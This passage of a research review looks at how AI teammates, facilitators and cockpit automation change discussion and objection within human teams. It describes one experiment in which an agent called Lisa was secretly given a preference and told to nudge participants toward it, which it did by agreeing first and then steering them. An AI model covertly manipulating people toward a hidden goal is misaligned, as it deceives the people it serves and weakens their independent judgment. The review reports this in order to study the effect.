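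But this was an observational study, in which nobody controlled when a team consulted the ventilator, so the order of events doesn't establish cause. A nurse may check the ventilator because they already doubt the diagnosis, and voice that doubt afterwards. A sudden fall in the patient's oxygen could lead the same person to check the machine and to question the treatment. A skilled team may also be better at both reading the ventilator and raising objections. The researchers themselves name randomised trials as the way to establish cause. Such a trial would give the ventilator's information to randomly chosen teams and compare how often members of each team object.

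The better teams did not speak up significantly more often than the other half, nor did the two halves differ significantly in the frequency of any other coded behaviour. They differed only in which behaviours tended to follow which. The contrast with colleagues may also arise simply because the analysis looks only at the next event, and after one person asks another a question, the next event is usually more talk about the answer.

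Every team worked with the same ventilator, so the study can't show what would happen with a more or less autonomous one. Bienefeld and colleagues expect the type and level of autonomy to matter. They also see a risk in their result, because staff who learn to "hide behind the technology" may stop raising equally valid concerns that no machine supports.

### Agents that join in unasked

Two experiments published in November 2026 tested AI agents that could take the initiative, unlike the chatbot and the ventilator. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, put a "scouting agent" into text chats among baseball fans. The agent reads the conversation and estimates whether the group needs information, for example because members are unsure of a fact or have made a claim that conflicts with known evidence.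 If so, it searches the web and posts a short, sourced message. It waits longer between messages when the need is less urgent.

Groups of four or five had four and a half minutes to forecast either which team would win a game or how many runs the two teams would score in total. For every question, the researchers put the agent in a random half of the groups, then swapped the halves for the next question. Groups picked the winner correctly in 60.0% of games without the agent and 76.4% with it, leaving out the few forecasts too close to count as a pick. That difference is only just significant, but forecast error, a finer measure, also fell by 25%, which is stronger evidence. The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of total runs, which were right less than half the time with or without it.

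The fans averaged 0.66 messages a minute each in both conditions. The agent contributed 18% of the messages in its groups, far below the 40% that the AI wrote in Choi and colleagues' survival task. This counts against the idea that an AI with initiative must crowd people out. But the fans' count includes messages addressed to the agent, so they may still have talked to each other less. The researchers also did not count objections.

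In one exchange they reproduce, a group was leaning toward the Boston Red Sox, and the agent posted evidence that the San Francisco Giants' pitcher had been doing well lately. The group became slightly less confident but stayed with Boston, which won by two runs. Optimists hope people will respond to an active AI this way, taking in a new fact and still deciding for themselves, but this is one example that the researchers chose. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company that makes both the agent and the chat platform.

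The agent's facts may have improved the forecasts without improving the discussion. Schumann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a chatbot that gave baseball statistics only on request. People contributed significantly more evenly when the chatbot was present. Neither study compared an agent that volunteers information with one that waits to be asked, so they can't show what initiative adds.

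The other experiment measured replies directly. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, assigned 221 students to nine online threads about Thanksgiving memories. Three threads had only people, and in three others generic AI agents could comment after every second human comment. In the last three, the agents could comment just as often but wrote in the style of particular kinds of Reddit user. The AI comments were not labelled, though all students were told in the consent form that AI agents might take part.

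| | People only | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted and got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to an AI, per person | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Similarity between people's posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard", out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Without an AI, almost two-thirds of the people who posted got no answer. The agents fixed most of that by replying to about 70% of participants themselves. People also wrote more replies in total when agents were present, 0.67 each with the generic agents and 0.77 with the persona agents, compared with 0.48 without any. But with the generic agents, replies to other people fell by about a quarter. Those agents asked a question in 68% of their comments, and the students often answered, which is the effect the first view predicts. With the persona agents, which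 asked fewer questions and mostly told stories in the first person, people replied to each other about as much as they did without an AI.

The students also covered a wider range of subjects when agents were present. Posts in the human-only threads kept returning to themes like football and dinners with friends, while people in the AI threads also brought up games, films and other holidays. This suggests that an active AI need not narrow what people say. However, each condition had only three threads, so one unusual thread could shift its average a lot. People sharing Thanksgiving memories also have nothing to decide and little to dispute, so the experiment provides little evidence about challenge, though it is informative about discussion.

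### Facilitators that don't know the answer

An AI with no facts of its own is a better test of whether an active AI improves what people do, because it can help only by getting them to share the facts they have. An AI that posts facts adds information to a discussion even if no one else does.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports the largest such test. Groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's facts favoured the second-best city. The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to have no help, a single opening message asking everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator or a GPT-4o facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had the same instructions, which were to make sure everyone contributed and to keep a running list of pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever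 somebody addressed it.

Groups with the AI facilitator shared more information, mainly because the least active members took more part. The first view expects an AI to silence these members, so this is a clear success for information flow. Members' opinions of the task and of their group suffered little. But the groups' choice of city did not improve significantly with either an AI or a human facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that sharing more of the facts was not enough to overcome the hidden profile.

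Córdova and colleagues got a better result with a more selective facilitator. Their 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. After each message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, to prompt someone who had gone quiet or to argue for an alternative, and it intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. GPT-5 was not given the candidates' qualities. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

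In each of the two AI conditions, 26 of 46 groups (57%) chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without the AI. People sent about as many messages with the AI as without it. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 out of six compared with 1.7.

More information can't be the whole explanation, though. Groups whose members got private messages did just as well, although they revealed only 1.9 of those facts, not significantly more than 1.7. Both kinds of group clearly agreed more. They sent nearly 60% more messages endorsing a choice, allowing for how much they wrote, and their odds of voting unanimously were more than four times as high. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members picked the best candidate. So if two members already had the right answer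 and the AI's summary helped persuade the third, the group went from wrong to right without anyone revealing a new fact.

That may be good facilitation, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that an active AI makes people speak up. The researchers coded questions, facts, coordination and agreement, but had no category for objections. The third member in that example might have followed the evidence or just given in.

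It's hard to say why one facilitator improved decisions and the other didn't. The second experiment used smaller groups and a newer model, and its facilitator spoke when it judged that it could help instead of on a timer. It also argued for alternatives, which the first facilitator wasn't instructed to do. Both experiments compared groups with and without an AI facilitator, and neither varied how freely the AI could intervene.

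### When the agent stayed out of it

A master's thesis from Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), varied what an AI agent did in group discussions. Each group had three people and an agent, who chatted on the messaging app LINE, and was given a hidden profile to solve. One type of agent asked questions to draw out information, one pulled together what people had already said, one did both, and one did not intervene in the discussion.

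The groups whose agent did not intervene made the most accurate decisions, and their members felt most strongly that they had decided for themselves. The agent that asked questions got people to disclose significantly more private facts, but those groups had more to process and no help putting it together, and they were less satisfied and made worse decisions. Members liked the agent that summarised and found it helpful, but they did not share much more or make better decisions.

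This result is awkward for the optimistic view, because the questioning agent did what that view recommends. The experiment also comes closer than the others to testing initiative, since every group had an AI and only its interventions changed. But the agents differed in the kind of help they gave as well as in how much they intervened. Hsu also lists as a limitation that some people preferred the right option from the start. If more of them happened to be in the groups with the silent agent, those groups would have had an easier task.

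The finding also fits the city experiment, where groups shared more information but did not make better choices. If the clinic team's AI asks everyone for a new point about site B, someone still has to combine the answers. Hsu found that an agent that both asked questions and summarised offset part of the harm caused by asking questions alone, but its groups were still less accurate than those whose agent did not intervene.

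## The view that role, manner and interface matter more than the level of autonomy

The first two views differ on what happens when an AI gets more freedom. On the third view, an AI's place in the conversation, how it talks and what people call it matter more than how much freedom it has, so two AIs that are equally free to speak can have opposite effects on a team.

In the airstrip example, an AI that may post at any time could write, "The airstrip near site B stays open all year. Does anyone know it better than I do?" The logistics officer would probably confirm the fact and add to it. The same AI could instead write that the doctor's case for site A leaves out the airstrip, and the next person with a doubt might keep quiet to avoid similar treatment. Or it could send the fact privately to the doctor, who might not pass it on. The AI's autonomy is the same in all three cases, because it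 takes the initiative and has no decision authority.

This view could also explain why the experiments so far disagree. In the Thanksgiving threads, both kinds of agent could comment equally often, but replies between people fell only when the agents kept asking questions. The AI in the Irvine students' mountain-rescue chats may have dominated because it behaved poorly as a teammate, not because it had too much autonomy.

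### At the table, by invitation or in private

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a talking AI agent into video calls between two people. They recruited 18 pairs of people who already knew each other and asked them to act as consultants to a fictional high school. Each pair held three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, one about a set of school pizzas, one about a course in global citizenship and one about the layout of a school on Mars.

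The agent, Lisa, ran on GPT-4o and had a cartoon face. It answered when someone said its name. It could also raise a virtual hand, or start talking after three seconds of silence, and the software muted it if anyone spoke over it. Each pair used a different arrangement for each discussion:

| Arrangement | Where Lisa appeared | What Lisa could do unasked | What the pair controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
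| At the table | Beside the two people, equally prominent | Raise a hand with an audible ping, or speak in a pause | Nothing, except by talking to it |
| By invitation | Smaller, outside the table | Raise a hand silently; once invited, the same as at the table | A button to bring it in or send it out |
| In private | In a separate room for each person | Nothing in the shared conversation, which it could not hear | Whether and when to visit it |

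The researchers gave each participant an initial preference. In the Mars discussion, one leaned toward gyms and mental health spaces, and the other strongly favoured science labs. Unknown to the participants, Lisa also had a preference, for cultural and creative spaces, and instructions to nudge them toward it.

To compare the conversations, the researchers labelled each turn with who spoke, what the speaker was doing and whether they were addressing Lisa. The labels for what the speaker was doing included introducing an idea, building on one, agreeing and disagreeing. The researchers labelled a turn as pushback if the speaker asked for missing details or pointed out a risk. Other labels covered talk about the agent, such as telling it to stop, planning how to use it or citing something it had said earlier.

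Software then recorded which labels tended to follow which within a moving window of four turns, because pairs usually spent about four turns on a topic. This turned each discussion into a network of links between labels. A link might run from a new idea to a disagreement.

The networks for discussions at the table and in private differed by 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered large. The difference was 1.8 when the comparison covered only what people said to or about Lisa. These figures measure how much the conversations differed overall, not whether any one behaviour, such as disagreement, became more common. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, since people who had visited Lisa alone had to report back what it said.

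The researchers base their findings about disagreement itself on the network diagrams and on watching the recordings. Pairs disagreed with Lisa more when it was at the table, whether it was there from the start or invited later, than when they met it in private. The person with the stronger preference usually objected first, and the partner then began to question Lisa as well. In private, people rarely argued with Lisa and instead left the room if they disliked an answer.

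This is a problem for the first view, which expects people to object least when an AI is always present and free to speak. Someone who objects in front of a colleague can win that colleague's support, which isn't possible when they are alone with an AI.

Lisa's influence was also harder to notice in private. One participant asked whether cooking could bring students together. Lisa praised the idea and then suggested tracing where each ingredient came from, which suited its hidden aim of teaching students to see the world as one connected system. Another pair had agreed to build the course around cultural experiences, but after seeing Lisa separately, they came back talking about trade. Because Lisa began by agreeing with people, they took its suggestions as support for their own ideas.

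Private access also made some pairs more combative. In one pair, each person secretly asked Lisa for help against the other, and one of them wanted an argument that would "destroy" the partner's reasoning. People often reported only the parts of Lisa's answers that helped their own case. So colleagues may have challenged each other plenty, but some of their arguments came from an AI that neither of them was questioning.

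Participants said they were less blunt with Lisa than they would have been in private, because their partner was watching and might judge them. This politeness held back objections. Many also treated Lisa as a third co-worker. They let it finish, invited it to speak when the conversation flagged and asked it to check decisions they had already agreed on, all of which gave it more chances to push its preference.

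The button that sent Lisa away did little to prevent this. When pairs saw the raised hand, they invited Lisa in out of curiosity, earlier than they had meant to. Most then left it there for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly annoyed them, because removing it meant negotiating with their partner. But pairs had often produced some ideas before inviting Lisa in, and Lisa then built on those. In the other two arrangements, Lisa supplied more of the new ideas and the people built on them. A short delay before the AI joins may therefore reduce its control over how a discussion starts.

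The questionnaire results only partly support the recordings. Participants with strong preferences said they checked the validity of Lisa's claims significantly more in the by-invitation arrangement than in either of the others. Johnson and colleagues report no significant difference in checking between the table and the private rooms, the two arrangements that differed most in open disagreement. Participants with flexible preferences reported about the same amount of checking in all three arrangements.

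Participants also rated Lisa's influence on their final decision about equally in all three arrangements. This could mean that they didn't notice Lisa's private influence, or that Lisa had no more influence in private. The researchers inferred the influence from the conversations and do not report a measure of how far each pair moved toward Lisa's preference.

### A supportive or a contrarian manner

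*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* provides a cleaner test, because its AI agents differed in manner but not in autonomy. The 905 participants worked in groups of three that included up to two AI agents. Each group did one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in winter, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, or inventing a film plot. The agents had display names such as Kevin or Bob, and the researchers told participants only afterwards that these members were AI.

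A supportive agent encouraged people and helped them agree, while a contrarian agent questioned assumptions and argued against whatever view was emerging. About every 25 seconds, each agent read the chat and had a 50% chance of posting, up to a limit of three messages in a row. Their messages were about equally long.

The table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people, in standard deviations:

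| Outcome | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, as members rated it | No significant difference | 0.67 lower |
| Discussion quality, as trained raters scored it | 0.59 higher | 0.86 lower |
| Individual improvement on the survival task | No significant difference | 0.85 higher |

The opposite effects on discussion quality are the best evidence for the third view, since the two AIs had equal initiative and neither had any decision authority. Group size can't explain the contrast either, because both kinds of group had two people. The contrast also didn't depend on recognizing the AI, since participants correctly identified only 31% of the AI teammates and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI.

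But the raters scored the group's whole chat, and the AI was one of its three participants. A cheerful agent that welcomes every idea may raise the collaboration score even if the two people talk to each other no differently. The researchers also didn't count objections. Low psychological safety makes speaking up harder, but some people may have argued more because they had a contrarian to argue with.

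People who had worked with a contrarian AI on the survival task felt less safe but did better when they repeated the ranking alone, so a pleasant discussion isn't always the most useful one. The AI's manner may not be the whole reason, because people grouped with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups. Any AI that knows something about winter survival could have taught them a better ranking.

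It's also unclear how far these results apply when people know they're working with an AI. Someone who thinks Kevin is a person may conclude that the team is hostile, while someone who knows Kevin is software may just find it irritating and feel no less safe with the other human.

### Permission, explanations and the sense of being a team

Two experiments varied how much an AI could do by itself. They measured people's attitudes to the AI but not what people said to colleagues.

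Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, paired each of 44 people with an AI, played by a researcher following a script, to set up a simulated computer network. The person moved the cables and the AI configured the devices. The study changed the AI's decision authority directly. For some participants the AI asked permission before every action, and for the others it announced what it would do and then did it.

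Everyone worked with two versions of the AI. One showed its commands and explained why it used them, and the other only announced when it started and finished a task.

Whether the AI needed permission made no significant difference to how much people trusted it. Unexpectedly, participants trusted the AI significantly more if it explained less, giving it an average score of 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.77 for the one that explained more. They also thought it more competent. The researchers suggest that frequent explanations during the task may have overloaded people. Only 14% of participants asked for further explanation.

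This result seems to support the third view, because the way the AI communicated mattered and its authority did not. But the trust scores are strangely low. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement with statements such as "the agent was trustworthy", so participants hardly trusted either version of the AI, even though it did simple work from a script. Reading the scale the wrong way round would also produce averages this low, and would mean that people actually trusted the AI more when it explained more. With 44 people divided between two levels of authority, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of authority.

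Less trust might also be good. A person who can see the AI's commands can check them, and may trust the AI less because they have noticed a problem. Hauptman and colleagues measured trust but not whether participants checked the commands, and no participant had a human colleague to consult.

In the other experiment, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025, *Is it me or is it us*) had 94 people rate agents with no, partial and high autonomy on four measures: how much the person and the agent depended on each other, how distinct their roles were, whether the agent seemed a team member or a tool, and how strongly people identified with the team. Ratings were higher for partial autonomy than for none on all four, but did not differ significantly between partial and high autonomy on any.

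The researchers describe this as an inverted U, in which participants felt most like a team when the agent had partial autonomy, but a plateau fits the result just as well. In open answers, participants treated collaboration and human-like cues as more important than further autonomy once an agent had some.

People don't necessarily challenge an AI more, or less, when it feels like a teammate. They were polite to Lisa, an AI, because it resembled a co-worker, but they also objected to it more openly when it sat with them at the table than when they used it as a tool in private.

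### Calling the AI an employee

A name or job title can change how people treat an AI's work, even when the work is identical. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

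The researchers then ran an experiment, with usable results from 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told one group that the drafts were produced with an AI tool, a second that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee. All three groups received the same documents.

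Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It mattered only for managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts. Each cell in the table shows the average with the "AI tool" label, followed by the change when the label was "AI employee".

| Outcome | No AI agents on the company's chart | AI agents on the company's chart |
|---|---|---|
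| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.49, up 0.015 | 0.44, down 0.069 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 45%, down 3 points | 50%, up 22 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 62%, up 0.5 points | 51%, down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 12%, up 2 points | 19%, up 8 points |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of their corrections that were right. In companies with AI agents on the organization chart, managers scored 16% lower when the author was labeled an "AI employee". Labeling the author a human employee caused no such drop, so the word "employee" alone can't explain it.

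Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work, which they have to check, and an AI employee's output as someone else's. Some of the responsibility then passes to the AI, which can't be held accountable because a company can't discipline it as it would a person. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company where, when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

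The rise in requests for another review is partly encouraging. These managers checked less carefully themselves, but they were also more likely to ask for help when they had missed a lot and to go without it when they hadn't. In a real team, such a request might start a discussion that the manager's own review didn't, or it might let everyone assume that somebody else will check. We can't tell which from this experiment, because every manager worked alone.

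The finding also rests on a small part of the sample. If about 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their company's chart, as in the survey, the result comes from fewer than 200 people, or around 60 for each label. Companies that choose to put AI on the chart also tend to be larger and keener on AI. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did.

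Krass makes clear that the effect appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the org chart, but not every summary for business readers does. BCG, whose research institute took part in the experiment, reports in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was treated as an employee, but does not mention that there was no significant effect among managers as a whole.

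### Where role and autonomy overlap

Role and interface usually change along with the level of autonomy, so it is hard to say that they matter more. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their three arrangements changed both how present the agent was and how much control people had over it. Controlling when an AI may speak limits its initiative. The agent, Lisa, could start talking on its own at the table, needed an invitation to join from outside, and could not speak to the pair from the private rooms.

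Someone could therefore describe the same experiment as a test of initiative, and conclude that people disagreed with the AI more openly when it had more initiative. That conclusion would count even more strongly against the first view, but it wouldn't support the third. The private version of Lisa also couldn't hear the pair's discussion, so it had less information as well as less freedom.

The comparison between the table and the invitation is more useful here because Lisa had nearly the same freedom in both arrangements for much of the time. Most pairs kept Lisa at the table once they had invited it. Participants with strong preferences still reported more checking when Lisa had come by invitation. Inviting the AI may have made them pay more attention to what it said. Knowing they could still send it away may also have mattered, even though they seldom did.

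An AI's role is also hard to separate from its level of autonomy. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found AI in three roles. As an assistant it supported their decisions, as an arbiter it made decisions that they had to explain to others, and as a manager it directed their work. These roles differ mainly in decision authority, so calling an arbiter an assistant would not give anyone the power to overrule it.

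The word "employee" may carry similar information. Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee partly by its formal decision rights, and their example is an accounts agent that can schedule routine invoices for payment but needs a manager's approval before the money goes out. A manager who works with such an agent has reason to think an "AI employee" does more by itself than a tool. The label may have had an effect in those companies because people associate it with autonomy.

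The experiment on supportive and contrarian agents avoids this problem because both agents had the same level of autonomy. It shows that manner matters a good deal, but it can't show whether manner matters more than autonomy, because autonomy never varied. To rank the two, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment, as Hauptman and colleagues did with explanations and permission, but in teams with enough people to disagree with each other.

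## Does team talk change with the level of automation, or with the presence of a machine?

The three views predict different results from an experiment that varies only the AI's autonomy and keeps its role and tone the same. If autonomy makes people quieter, members of teams with the more autonomous AI will talk to each other less and object less often. If a more active AI encourages people to speak up, they will do both more. If role and tone matter more than autonomy, the teams will behave much alike.

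The experiment also needs teams with no AI. Suppose researchers count how often the three people in the clinic team reply to each other in half an hour. With invented numbers, three of the possible results look like this:

| What quiets people | No AI | AI that answers when asked | AI that also speaks unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its presence | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Its initiative | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Some of each | 40 | 34 | 28 |

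In every row, people with the most autonomous AI exchange 12 fewer replies than people with no AI. Comparing only the first and last columns, as the Irvine experiments did, would show the same drop in all three cases.

Researchers would need to test decision authority separately, by comparing teams whose AI proposes a site and waits for approval with teams whose AI books the site and tells them afterwards. They would also have to record how much the AI writes, because an AI that is allowed to speak unasked will usually write more. If people talk less because of the extra text, limiting its length might help as much as limiting the AI's freedom.

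Cockpit researchers came fairly close to this design decades ago. They could switch an autopilot on or off without changing the aircraft, mission or crew size.

### Crews with and without an autopilot

An autopilot has authority over a narrow job. Once the crew has set a course and altitude, it works the controls without further approval, but it takes no part in the conversation. Switching it on both raises the level of automation and adds a machine that wasn't flying before, so comparing "on" with "off" can't separate the two effects.

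In *Impact Of Automation On Aircrew Communication And Decision-Making Performance*, Bowers, Deaton and colleagues (1995) assigned 48 pilots to two-person crews, which flew a simple simulator either manually or with automation. The crews received information about an unfolding disaster and had to agree on what to do. Crews with automation performed no better than manual crews, and their communication differed in several respects. Maclsaac (1998), in *The Effect of Automation on Helicopter Crew Communication*, describes these differences as changes in what each crew member initiated.

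MacIsaac adapted the experiment for helicopters, with 28 pilots in 14 crews. Each crew flew from Daytona Beach toward Orlando on a desktop simulator. The weather got worse on the way, and the control tower eventually told the crew that the airport had closed and they should go elsewhere. Seven crews flew manually, and seven were told to use the autopilot as much as possible. Raters who did not know which crews had the autopilot sorted 25 minutes of each crew's talk into nine categories.

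| Kind of remark | Seven manual crews | Seven crews with autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observations about the flight | 433 | 329 |
| Acknowledgements, such as "roger" | 301 | 207 |
| Commands | 253 | 174 |
| Questions | 185 | 118 |
| Unrelated to the task | 181 | 18 |
| Replies with some content | 160 | 173 |
| Statements of intent | 147 | 141 |
| Suggestions | 97 | 77 |
| Unclear | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 1,771 | 1,241 |

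Crews with the autopilot made 30% fewer remarks, or 23% fewer excluding talk unrelated to the task. That unrelated talk nearly disappeared, which accounted for almost a third of the overall drop. Questions fell by more than a third.

The two crew members also changed in different ways. Copilots' suggestions fell from an average of 6.7 to 3.1, while those of the pilots in command rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.9. Copilots made far fewer observations with the autopilot on (21, against 35), while pilots in command made about the same number. Copilots announced their intentions less often, and pilots in command did so more often. So a larger share of the talk came from the pilot in command.

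Maclsaac had no separate category for challenges. The definitions and examples came from Bowers and colleagues, so the earlier study probably didn't count challenges separately either. Objections are scattered among the other categories. One example of a suggestion is "I don't think this is gonna get us there", which is an objection. The examples of talk unrelated to the task include "I'm not comfortable here", although that could be the most important remark of a flight. Copilots made fewer remarks of both kinds, so they may well have challenged their pilots less. But a proposal to tell air traffic control about a change of plan also counts as a suggestion, and the totals don't show which kind of suggestion became less frequent.

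If copilots did object less, the reason may have been their workload rather than deference to the machine. Maclsaac's explanation is that copilots had to program the autopilot with a keyboard and mouse, which left them less time to look around and think about the route. Pilots no longer had to steer, so they had more time to plan. Some kept up what Maclsaac calls "nervous chatter" about their next moves, apparently because they weren't used to flying with their hands off the controls. If pilots had programmed the autopilot instead, copilots might have talked more.

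Thornton (1992), in *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination*, used a stronger design, in which every crew flew both with and without an autopilot. Forty-eight pairs of student pilots made one trip each way in a simulated Cessna. Half of the pairs had calm air on both trips, and the other half had wind and turbulence. All the pairs had to collect relief supplies and work out which route would bring the most useful ones to a disaster site.

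The autopilot held the aircraft's height more accurately and reduced the crews' workload. But in rough air, crews chose worse routes with the autopilot on, scoring an average of 13.8 out of 17, compared with 15.9 when they flew manually. In calm air, they scored higher with the autopilot on, but the difference was smaller. Freeing the two-person crews from manual flying did not reliably help them think through a joint decision.

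Thornton's raters counted and graded seven kinds of behaviour, including assertiveness, the closest measure of challenge in any of these cockpit studies. Crew coordination differed in both frequency and quality between automated and manual flights, but that result is for coordination in general and doesn't establish whether crew members asserted themselves more or less.

Workload could account for many of these changes. Thornton describes an experiment by Kleinman and Serfaty in which members of two-person teams sent each other more messages as their task went from easy to moderately hard, then fewer as it became harder still, though they kept passing each other resources throughout. People may have no need to talk when they have little to do, and no time to talk when they are very busy. An autopilot that makes one member busier and the other less busy can therefore change who talks, even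 if neither trusts the autopilot more than their colleague.

### Airliners with more and less automation

Passenger jets differ in how automated they are, so comparing them can help show whether crew talk changes with the level of automation. Maclsaac's review of earlier research describes several such comparisons, and their results conflict.

In 1989, Costley, Johnson and Lawson compared crews on airline flights in three increasingly automated Boeings, the 737-200, the 737-300 and the 757. Crews asked significantly fewer questions in the 757, and the researchers saw a trend towards less talk between pilots as automation increased. All three aircraft had some automation, so the trend can't come simply from adding automation to a cockpit that had none. But Lyall found no significant difference in the amount of flight-related talk between the two 737s. Pilots who switched between the two during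 a trip talked more than those who stayed on one type, so people may talk more when they have to keep adjusting to different equipment.

NASA's *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* compared airline pilots flying a simulated mission in either the traditional DC-9 or the MD-88, a version of the same aircraft with computer screens and more automation. Performance differed little, but the differences all favored the DC-9 crews, who also reported a lower workload. According to Maclsaac, a later analysis by Veinott and Irwin found that MD-88 crews communicated more often and asked more questions.

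More automation was associated with fewer questions in the 757 but more in the MD-88. The MD-88 crews' heavier workload may partly explain this, since a pilot who can't tell what the computer is doing has to ask someone. The aircraft also differ in layout and in their pilots' experience. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the machine's freedom to act.

The reported differences do not include challenge. Some questions are polite objections, such as "Are you sure about that heading?", and others only request information, such as a radio frequency. If crews in the 757 asked fewer questions just to request information, they lost very little.

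Autopilot studies conflict in much the same way. Thornton cites Straus and Cooper, who analysed 24 crews from a larger simulator experiment and found that crews exchanged more information when the autopilot was available. But MacIsaac found less talk of nearly every kind. A single rule, such as "more automation means less talk", seems unlikely to fit all of these results.

### Which part of the work the machine takes over

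Wright (2002), in *The Effects of Automation on Team Performance and Team Coordination*, offers a reason for the conflict. Wright kept the task the same and varied how much a computer helped with gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action. Two people had to defend a base from enemy aircraft. One watched a radar screen and fired missiles. The other used reports from reconnaissance planes to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. Each needed the other's information to do the job.

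Four conditions combined different degrees of automation in these stages, and automating each stage had a different effect. When the computer gathered more of the information, the pair talked less but gave each other more information per request. When it did more of the analysis, outside observers rated the pair's coordination higher. When it made more of the choices, teams defended the base better on easy runs, but their workload was higher.

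The first result is useful because people talked less but gave more information for each request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people normally make 20 requests and pass on 30 pieces of information, but with the computer's help they make six requests and pass on 18. Their talk falls by about half, from 50 remarks to 24, while the information given per request doubles, from 1.5 pieces to three. Much of the lost talk was one person asking the other to read something out.

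This is the best available evidence that a machine's share of the work affects talk between people, because Wright compared several forms of automation in one team task. It fits none of the three views perfectly. Talk fell, as the first view predicts, but it fell because the machine took over gathering information, not because it could act on its own. Wright measured how much people said, how well they coordinated, how well they performed and how hard they found the task. He did not measure challenge, so we don't know whether the pair argued less about which planes to shoot down.

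Counting words also leaves out what crew members learn by watching each other. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, collected incident reports in which pilots had relied on this. In one, a horn sounded at 35,000 feet to warn of low cabin pressure. Before the captain had analysed the problem, the first officer had cut the throttles, extended the speed brakes and started an emergency descent without saying a word. The captain could see what the first officer was doing and knew why from the horn. Segal points out that the only thing missing was a discussion of whether it was the right procedure.

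The captain lost almost no information when the first officer stayed silent, but did lose the chance to object before the aircraft began descending. A machine with decision authority could also act without announcing it, and the captain could not see what it was doing by watching its hands.

Segal then studied airline pilots who used different electronic checklists in a NASA simulator. The design affected both how they worked with the aircraft and how they cooperated with each other. The experiment varied the interface, not autonomy, so it supports the third view more than the other two. It also suggests that an interface can reduce the information crew members get by watching each other, which transcripts don't record. Thornton reports that pilots told the NASA researcher Earl Wiener that automation made it physically difficult to see what the other crew member was doing. Everyone in the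 cockpit can see a pilot pull a lever, but they may not notice when a pilot types a command into a computer.

### AI systems with more and less freedom

Three newer experiments vary how much an AI is allowed to do. Their AIs resemble modern AI teammates more than an autopilot does, but the experiments provide less evidence about team talk.

Rebensky and colleagues tested four levels of decision authority for simulated drones. Each of 41 participants worked with four drones that photographed soldiers, who then had to be classified as friend, enemy or neutral. At the lowest level, the person did all the classifying. At the second, a drone suggested a classification in a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY". At the third, the drone's choice was preselected, and the person had to confirm or change it. At the highest, the drone recorded its own classification, which the person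 could review and correct. Every participant did a mission at each level, in rotating order.

Each step up in the drone's authority makes disagreeing more work relative to agreeing. A person who gets advice has to pick a category either way, so rejecting the drone's advice is as easy as accepting it. When the drone has already filled in the category, the person can agree with a single confirmation but has to make an extra choice to disagree. At the highest step, agreeing takes no effort, while disagreeing means going back to something the drone has already dealt with. Greater authority could therefore reduce challenge even among people who trust the machine no more than before.

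Rebensky and colleagues' design suits a test of autonomy, but each team had only one human member, so they could not study discussion between people. The researchers measured performance, trust, stress, workload and how well the person thought the team worked together. Adding a second person to each team would show whether the two discuss a doubtful photograph more when the drone only gives advice.

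In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann and colleagues varied how much an AI teammate affected the resources it shared with people. People's own performance could stop improving if the AI's influence grew over time, but a decrease in its influence could encourage them to do better. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more demanding. Influence over shared resources differs somewhat from authority, since an AI could use up a resource that anyone is free to take. The study measured people's performance and their opinions of the AI and the team, but not what they said to each other.

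Participants' acceptance of the AI did not consistently follow these effects. They accepted an AI that used its influence to serve their personal goals. In the clinic team, the logistics officer might welcome an AI that books the trucks the officer wanted, even if that left the engineer with less money for water pumps. The two could then react quite differently to the same authority, and a team average would hide the difference.

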